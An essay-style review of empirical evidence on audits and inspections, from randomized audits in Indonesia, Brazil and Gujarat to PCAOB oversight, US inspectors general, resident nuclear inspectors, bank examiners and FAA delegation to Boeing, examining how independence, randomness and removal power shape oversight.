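The audits were general but not random, since officials knew they were coming. The threat of an audit was what reduced theft. Engineers measured the roads before the main round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than the others. Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment, separating the villages by whether they expected an audit. Involving residents had a large effect on missing expenditure in villages that did not expect an audit, but the effect disappeared in those that did. They attribute this to people putting less effort into watching officials when they believe that competent auditors will do it. If they are right, a government that adds audits to a complaints system should not expect the full benefit of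 both.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they spend federal money, so these audits are both general and random. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) estimates that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. The sample covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. Because the lottery decided which municipalities had been audited before, the difference in corruption is unlikely to reflect an earlier difference in honesty.

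The 8% fall in Brazil isn't directly comparable with the larger fall in Indonesia, because the two figures measure different effects. Olken compared officials who were certain of an audit with officials who had little reason to expect one. In Brazil, every municipality in the lottery could still be audited, so the 8% excludes any corruption that the lottery deterred in all of them.

Zamboni and Litschig's *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018) came closer to measuring that wider effect. In their experiment, the annual risk of an audit rose temporarily by about 20 percentage points in randomly chosen municipalities. The usual risk was only 4–6% a year, according to a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, *How to reduce public procurement waste* (2012), so officials in the high-risk group faced roughly a one-in-four chance. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement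 fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. This is the best evidence here that officials respond to an audit they may never receive. It also fits Olken's suggestion that a government might get most of the benefit without auditing everyone.

The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of primary health care or on whether recipients of cash transfers met the eligibility rules. This may be because rigging a tender is a deliberate act that leaves documents behind, while poor care at a clinic may have many causes and no obvious culprit.

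Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. But some of the people responsible seem to escape these consequences. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior bureaucrats stayed in office after an audit even when the evidence of corruption was strong.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

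From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, and Levine (2012) presented the results to a congressional committee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

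The injury figures came from insurance claims, not the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so a good inspection can raise the recorded injury rate.

The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers also did not compare random inspections with those that follow a complaint or an accident, which make up about half of US safety inspections.

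The three researchers later studied a proper lottery, run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and covering 13,251 workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year they were chosen and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Inspectors never reached about 20% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years, so the two groups differed less than planned. The published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

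### Drawing lots or following suspicion

OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by lottery from among those with two to four times the average injury rate. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most, and that choosing those where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

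An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests the same thing. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random within this group. An earlier version of the paper reported that inspectors came more than twice as often and were more than twice as likely to cite a plant for a violation. The plants' compliance with emission limits improved only slightly, even though the programme was a success by those measures.

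The regulator had been choosing its targets fairly well. When it used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten visits. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That estimate depends on their model of how plants respond, and it comes from a regulator that used its discretion to pursue the worst polluters. The result would be different for a regulator that used its discretion to protect its friends.

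Suppose five of 100 factories cause most of the pollution, and inspectors can make 20 visits. If they choose factories at random, they will reach one of the five on average. If they instead list the 20 factories they suspect most, and their suspicions are good enough, the list might include four of the five. The fifth will then escape inspection for as long as its managers know how to keep it off the list.

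This problem arises in practice wherever the overseer's suspicions come from data that the organisation supplies. University of Pennsylvania researchers, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, warned that selecting workplaces by reported injury rate leads OSHA to inspect many firms that obey the rules and miss dangerous ones that under-report. Complaint totals can mislead inspectors in the same way.

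Inspectors in the example could make 15 visits to the factories they suspect most and choose the other five at random from the remaining 85. They would give up a little efficiency, but every factory off the list would face about a 6% chance of a visit each year. If the random visits keep turning up serious polluters, the inspectors also learn that their list is poor. Duflo and colleagues could judge the regulator's targeting, and Johnson and colleagues could estimate how to improve OSHA's, only because some inspections were chosen at random. The case for choosing entirely at random is strongest where an overseer has no trustworthy information about risk, or where people suspect it of favouritism.

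### Why some audits changed conduct

The audits that worked reached people who had something to steal and had not expected to be audited. Indonesian officials' chance of being audited rose from 4% to 100%, and all of them handled cash. In Gujarat, by contrast, the worst polluters were already inspected often, so most of the additional inspections went to plants with less pollution to cut.

The consequences of violations also differed. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the costs of regulation in Gujarat fell largely on extreme polluters, so an ordinary violator could receive more visits and citations without losing much. In Indonesia prosecutions were rare, but village officials had to face their neighbours. The audits had the most effect where the village head was due for re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that missing expenditure in those villages would fall to about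 6%. Bobonis and colleagues (2016) similarly found that audits in Puerto Rico that mayors could foresee reduced corruption in the short term if the results came out before an election. Later audits of the same municipalities showed no lasting improvement, so a government has to keep auditing to keep the benefit.

None of these researchers assigned penalties at random, so the explanation depends on comparing places that differ in many other ways. It is, however, consistent with the deterrence condition.

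Audits can also push misconduct, or simply caution, into areas the auditors don't check. Olken's auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely, relative to other villagers, to work on the road for pay. Some of these relatives may have been good workers, but Olken found hints that officials were replacing one way of profiting from the project with another.

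In Chile, audits discouraged officials from buying through auctions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that auditors ran more than twice as many checks on purchases made by auction as on comparable contracts that officials awarded directly, and detected twice as many infractions, because auctions have more rules to break. Purchasing officers expected severe consequences for an infraction, so they held fewer auctions. Competition between suppliers fell, and existing suppliers won more often.

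Both problems come from what the auditors chose to examine, so a larger sample would not have solved either. In Indonesia, they found some fault in 90% of the villages they visited, but the faults were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and almost never proved theft. Olken's engineers learned more about theft by digging up the road than the auditors did.

The auditors' honesty also matters. Olken warns that auditors who return to the same villages every year may become easier to bribe, and suggests rotating them. Brazil sends its auditors for only two weeks, partly to keep them from forming relationships that could lead to bribery. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different way of paying auditors.

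## Who appoints and pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

In most private audit markets, the organisation under examination chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. Companies buy audits of their accounts this way, and so do factories that need to prove they are safe or clean. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every private audit market they knew of.

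Suppose an auditor chosen by its client will lose that client, and $600 in future profit, if it writes a strict report. If it writes a false report and the regulator finds out, it will lose its licence and $9,000 in future profit from all its clients. The auditor can therefore expect to make more money by lying if the chance of discovery is below about 7% (600/9,000). If someone other than the client assigns the work, a strict report no longer reduces the auditor's profit, so even a small chance of discovery is a reason to be accurate.

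### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's dirtier industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court anticipated conflicts of interest, so audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years running. The regulator could strip a cheating auditor of its certificate and void its reports on other plants.

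The plants still chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the system did not work. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. The researchers estimated that auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, actually cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

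Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. At these plants, a lottery assigned the auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

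Near the end of the experiment the engineers repeated readings at a sample of the other plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. The table shows how many readings of particles in chimney smoke fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Lottery assigns the auditor | 39% | 14% |

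Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lottery than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. These auditors were a good deal more impartial when they had a financial incentive to be, which counts against the view, traced by the researchers to Bazerman and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

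The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from it how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing the work. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with some checking. An auditor assigned by lottery cannot afford to take the readings if the fee is too low.

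More accurate reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

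The regulator's focus on extreme polluters explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants at up to one and a half times the limit. Some plants also ignored the audit rules altogether. Roughly three in ten submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and the researchers found signs that these included the dirtiest plants under the old system.

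Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system brings benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". The Gujarat regulator adopted the main changes across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. 3ie, which funded the research, reports that academic auditors recheck the work. The plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price and to an auditor they did not pick. This suggests that a regulator can let the audited party pay, provided it takes away that party's choice of auditor and power to bargain over the fee. A two-year trial cannot show whether this arrangement will keep working, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who recheck the readings might in time start colluding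 with the auditors.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

Large clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

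These are correlations, and some may have innocent explanations. A returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the earlier ones, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. But the finding on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, where a lottery ruled out that kind of explanation. The finding on returning auditors supports Olken's advice to rotate them.

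Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Reputation does not always keep a large auditor honest, even though it has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm in Gujarat. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's affairs, so Enron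 did not need to dismiss the firm to get him removed.

That November Enron admitted it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed.

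Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work, and can investigate and fine them. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors on its board. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not. The company under audit still hires and pays its auditor.

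PCAOB inspections are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings. Inspectors make yearly visits to audit firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose most of the audits they examine because they look risky, and some at random. Their task is harder than that of the engineers in Gujarat, who could measure the same chimney again, because they mainly read working papers and judge whether the evidence in them justified the auditor's opinion.

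Research suggests that these inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, based on whether the auditors' countries allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. However, countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections within the United States and found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections began. Investors apparently trusted the reported profits more, but this doesn't show that the accounts were more accurate.

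Many audits remain poor. The PCAOB reported that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones.

An auditor can also try to learn which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, another of the largest firms, hired former PCAOB staff and used them to obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. Its partners then reworked the files for some of these audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. KPMG did not pay the PCAOB's staff, but it had influence over some of them because they hoped to work there.

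The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, has little protection from the officials above it. The SEC appoints its members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. That provision was dropped under the Senate's budget rules, but the SEC's chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left that July. The PCAOB was still inspecting auditors at the start of 2026.

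### How an inspector general works

Public bodies can have auditors that they neither hire nor pay. Congress created inspectors general for major federal departments in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea to the Watergate scandal, after which Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments. Police overseers in Los Angeles and Ontario, Canada, have since adopted the title "inspector general".

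The president nominates a department's inspector general, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Congress funds the office. The inspector general works under the general supervision of the department's head, who usually cannot stop an audit or investigation. Twice a year the inspector general reports to the head, who must pass the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. If something is seriously wrong, the inspector general can send an urgent report, which the head must forward to Congress within seven days. These reporting rules make it hard for a department to hide a finding from Congress.

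An inspector general's office takes complaints from employees and the public through a hotline, and its auditors also decide for themselves which programmes to examine. A series of tips about one of the department's offices can lead to an audit of every similar office. Investigators are entitled to the department's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, though most inspectors general cannot compel people who have left the government to testify.

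Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them, discipline anyone or prosecute. This preserves the department's operational independence. It also means that inspectors general don't have to judge procedures they ordered themselves. The drawback is that a department can accept a recommendation and then do little about it.

### From one wiretap to 29 files

Between 2019 and 2021, the Justice Department's inspector general expanded an investigation of one case into an audit of a system. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is part of the department, must apply to a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The court sits in secret, and in most applications no opposing lawyer challenges the facts, so it depends on the FBI to include evidence that weakens the FBI's case.

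The people under surveillance could not complain, because the government does not tell them about it unless it plans to use the results against them in a legal proceeding. Even someone who guessed could not have checked the application for errors, because they would not have seen it. Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, was an exception, because journalists revealed in 2017 that the FBI had been wiretapping him. The surveillance set off a fierce political dispute, and in 2018 the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, opened a review at the request of the attorney general and members of Congress.

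Horowitz's team interviewed more than 100 witnesses and read over a million documents. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Page. One was that the FBI had not told the court that Page had previously given another US agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email on this point later pleaded guilty to a crime. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

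Three hand-picked teams had made these mistakes in one of the FBI's most sensitive cases, with senior officials watching. Horowitz therefore began an audit to find out what happened in ordinary cases. FBI rules required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in an application. His auditors chose 29 of the more than 700 applications to surveil US citizens and residents that eight field offices had submitted over five years.

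The auditors published their first results in March 2020. The FBI could not produce a file for four of the applications, and the other 25 files all had claims that were wrong, unsupported or inconsistent with the documents. The auditors found an average of about 20 such problems per application. In their final report, in September 2021, they counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules. After their own review of the 29 applications, the Justice Department and the FBI admitted 209 errors to the court. They considered four of these errors material, meaning that they could have affected the court's decision.

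The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the sample cannot give a reliable error rate for the whole FBI. Still, errors in all 25 of the files they reviewed suggest that errors were common. Even if nine in ten files had contained errors, 25 files drawn at random would all have contained them only about 7% of the time (0.9 to the power of 25). The sample also revealed a real problem with missing files, but overstated how common it was. Four of the 29 files were missing (14%), whereas the FBI's search of its records of more than 7,000 applications found about 180 with missing or incomplete files (less than 3%).

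The FBI and Justice Department lawyers had been checking some of these files for years and had also found many errors. But they told field offices in advance which applications they would check, so agents had time to find missing documents. Nobody had used the results to ask whether the whole system was failing.

Comparing the sampled applications with their files also could not reveal facts that the agents had left out of both, though it could reveal claims that lacked support. Omissions were among the most serious failings in the Page case, and Horowitz's team found them by interviewing people and reading widely. Their review of that one contested case showed how badly an application could mislead the court, but it took the audit to show that careless files were routine.

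The court had the power to reject the FBI's applications, which the inspector general lacked. After the 2019 report, the court publicly rebuked the FBI and demanded a plan for making applications more accurate. After the first audit results, it ordered the government to report on errors in the 29 cases. The inspector general's findings had more effect because a court with the power to refuse the FBI read them.

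### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They oversaw all but two of the cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

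The law has always let a president dismiss an inspector general, with publicity as the check. After Trump removed inspectors general in 2020 and said only that he had lost confidence in them, Congress amended the act in 2022. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted by Law & Crime). The delay gives legislators time to object and lets the inspector general finish urgent work. When Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, he gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

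Eight of the 17 sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, which she called "obvious", but she refused to reinstate the eight, as CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports. She held that losing the chance to serve a 30-day notice period was not an irreparable injury, and that Trump could dismiss them again after giving Congress proper notice. By then he had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

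Reyes postponed the remaining claims, including back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026) reports that the Court has since ruled that the president may remove these agency heads at will. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, and set a preliminary conference for late August. The former inspectors general are therefore still disputing what the government owes them, and winning is unlikely to return them to office.

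The deterrence condition also applies to presidents, and the president faced few consequences for breaking this rule. He removed the officials immediately, and eight months later a judge ruled that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them. Their offices kept their staff and legal powers, so audits could continue. But every successor knows how quickly they can be removed, and may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the president.

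### Hired auditors and inspectors general compared

The table sets out who controls each kind of auditor:

| | Gujarat auditor, old system | Gujarat auditor, reformed | US company auditor | US department's inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The plant | A lottery | Independent directors of the company | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Pay | The plant, at a negotiated price | A fixed fee | The company, at a negotiated price | Congress |
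| Access | Three short visits a year | Three visits, plus surprise rechecks | The company's books during the audit | The department's records all year, with limits in some security matters |
| Publication | Report to plant and regulator | Report to plant and regulator | Opinion published with the accounts | Most reports public, with summaries to Congress |
| Removal | The plant hires someone else | The regulator | The same directors | The president |

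An inspector general has more access than any hired auditor and doesn't need to please the department to be paid. But an inspector general has less protection from dismissal than an auditor under Gujarat's reform, because a president can dismiss the official who audits his own administration, while a plant manager in Gujarat cannot remove an unwelcome auditor. This weakness matters most when an inspector general's findings involve the White House, and less when they concern a wasteful contract that the president would be glad to see exposed.

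Anyone in such a post should be removable, since inspectors general can be lazy, biased or incompetent too. A safer arrangement is a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct that the accuser must prove to someone outside the audited organisation. After *Slaughter*, American courts might not let Congress protect federal officials in this way. That ruling does not bind other countries, or stop a private company from agreeing by contract not to choose or dismiss its own auditor. A similar question is whether frontier AI developers should fund their own evaluators.

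## Overseers stationed inside banks, nuclear plants and aircraft factories

Even an auditor whom nobody can dismiss learns mainly from records and may never discover what people omitted from them, as with the FBI's wiretap files. Some regulators therefore keep their own people on site all year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Bank regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some examiners work inside the bank. In aircraft factories, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied heavily on a cheaper arrangement, in which the manufacturer's own employees check work on the government's behalf.

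### What an overseer learns by being there

The NRC's predecessor tried out resident inspectors in 1974. The NRC had 20 of them by 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 it quickly extended the programme to every operating site. The NRC wanted the inspectors to know more about conditions at each plant, check the operator's performance for themselves and respond faster to incidents (NRC, 1997).

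Suppose a backup cooling pump fails its monthly test. Workers adjust it, repeat the test and record a pass. An auditor who samples the year's test records will probably conclude that the pump works. A resident inspector may hear about the failure at that day's planning meeting, and may have heard in the control room that the mechanics distrust this pump, a concern nobody would put in a report. The inspector is also there while managers are still deciding whether to keep the reactor running, when an objection causes the least disruption. The inspector can ask the engineer why the second test passed, and then look at the pump.

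The NRC's own records suggest that this daily contact matters. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, by the agency's executive director (King, 2026), covers ten years of inspections of how well plants find and fix their own problems. Inspectors made 972 findings, of which twelve were serious enough for a "White" rating, one step above the lowest. Residents and regional inspectors found all twelve during routine work and follow-up visits, and the team of outside inspectors who visited every two years found none. The comparison favours the residents, because they are there all year and the visiting team's main job was to judge whether the plant's system for correcting faults worked.

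### What happened when the bank examiners left

Examiners at a large bank read its internal risk reports, test samples of its loans and question the managers who set its limits. They write up problems as findings that the bank must fix, and the regulator can issue formal orders and fines if it doesn't. Almost all of this is confidential, so outsiders seldom learn how good the examiners are until a bank fails.

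An office move in 1983 left a regional regulator of savings and loan associations, lenders that mainly financed homes, short of supervisors. The regulator had to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left instead of moving, as Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* recounts. The two remaining field agents had almost 500 lenders to watch across 550,000 square miles.

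Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment, because it cut supervision for reasons unrelated to the lenders' conduct. The lenders made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, and more of them failed. The failures also cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent lenders. In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found that the extra risk-taking stopped after these staff arrived. Without this timing, the failures would prove little, because a collapse in oil and property prices also ruined many lenders in the region.

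This is good evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it does not show that examiners need to be stationed inside them. The same is true of *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), which compares banks of similar size that received different amounts of supervisory attention. The banks that received more held safer loans and coped better with industry downturns, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

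### Capture at the New York Fed

Examiners who work inside a bank also risk capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee. They depend on the bank's staff for documents, explanations and courtesy, and a harsh finding can upset people they see every day and make the next year unpleasant. Some may also hope to work for a bank later. Capture can happen without bribery, and examiners who have gradually accepted the bank's view of what is normal may still feel independent.

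In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to banks. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) reports that examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors, and that managers watered down findings through consensus decisions and layers of vetting. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim said senior officers asked him to remove this remark but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

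The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and stationed at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. She said it fired her for following Beim's recommendations, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). The Fed said it based such decisions only on performance.

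Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one recording, the senior Fed official at Goldman called a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank "legal but shady". After the Fed team questioned Goldman about the deal, some members of the team worried that they had pushed too hard. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the supervisory guidance she relied on did not have the force of law. No court decided why she lost her job, and her superiors may honestly have thought her finding was wrong. The recordings are better evidence of the caution Beim had described three years earlier than of why she was fired.

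### Warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

An overseer can also report a problem and still fail to get it fixed, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank lent to technology companies and had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next morning.

At that point it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In the Federal Reserve (2023) review of the failure, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first. He also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the weaknesses they found. They began preparing an enforcement action in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

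Barr traced part of the delay to a policy change. From 2019 the Fed had exempted all but the biggest banks from its strictest rules and encouraged less assertive supervision, as KQED reported. Supervisors felt they needed more evidence before acting, and kept gathering it while they sought consensus. Beim had criticised the same reliance on consensus at another branch of the Fed fourteen years earlier. More examiners inside the bank might have understood its weaknesses sooner, but their findings would have gone through the same slow process.

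### The rust at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Nuclear Engineering International described it as four inches by five, and six inches deep. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure alone, still kept the cooling water in. The water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks and evaporated, and the acid left behind had eaten away the steel. NRC investigators found that the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998.

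The plant had resident inspectors throughout those years. During a shutdown in 2000, someone showed one of them a photograph of rust and boric acid on the vessel lid. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, published the photograph in 2004. Inspectors also knew that corroded metal particles were clogging air filters in the building around the reactor, but they did not connect these signs with a hole in the lid.

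One reason is that in 1993 the NRC had accepted the industry's view that plants would notice leaks before serious corrosion occurred, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Boric acid deposits were a familiar nuisance at this kind of plant, and the NRC considered Davis-Besse well run. Someone who sees slightly more rust at each shutdown may compare it with the previous year's rust instead of with a clean lid. This habituation differs from capture because it can affect an inspector who has no sympathy for the company. A visitor from another plant might have been more alarmed by the photograph.

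Staff at the NRC's headquarters also hesitated. In late 2001, worried about similar cracks at other plants, they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this decision.

The NRC's task force on the episode judged it preventable and made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed 49 of them. The task force criticised the agency for, among other things, failing to put together information it already had. What the resident inspectors knew was useful only if it reached someone who understood its significance.

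### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Residents work for the regulator, but the FAA has delegated much of its approval work on new aircraft to staff whom Boeing selects and pays. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the 737 MAX entered service, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people. Delegation is practical because these engineers know the aircraft better than any visitor could. However, they have an insider's access without an independent auditor's protection from pressure.

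Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in such roles reported undue pressure.

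The FAA's own staff were also slow to act on what they knew. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

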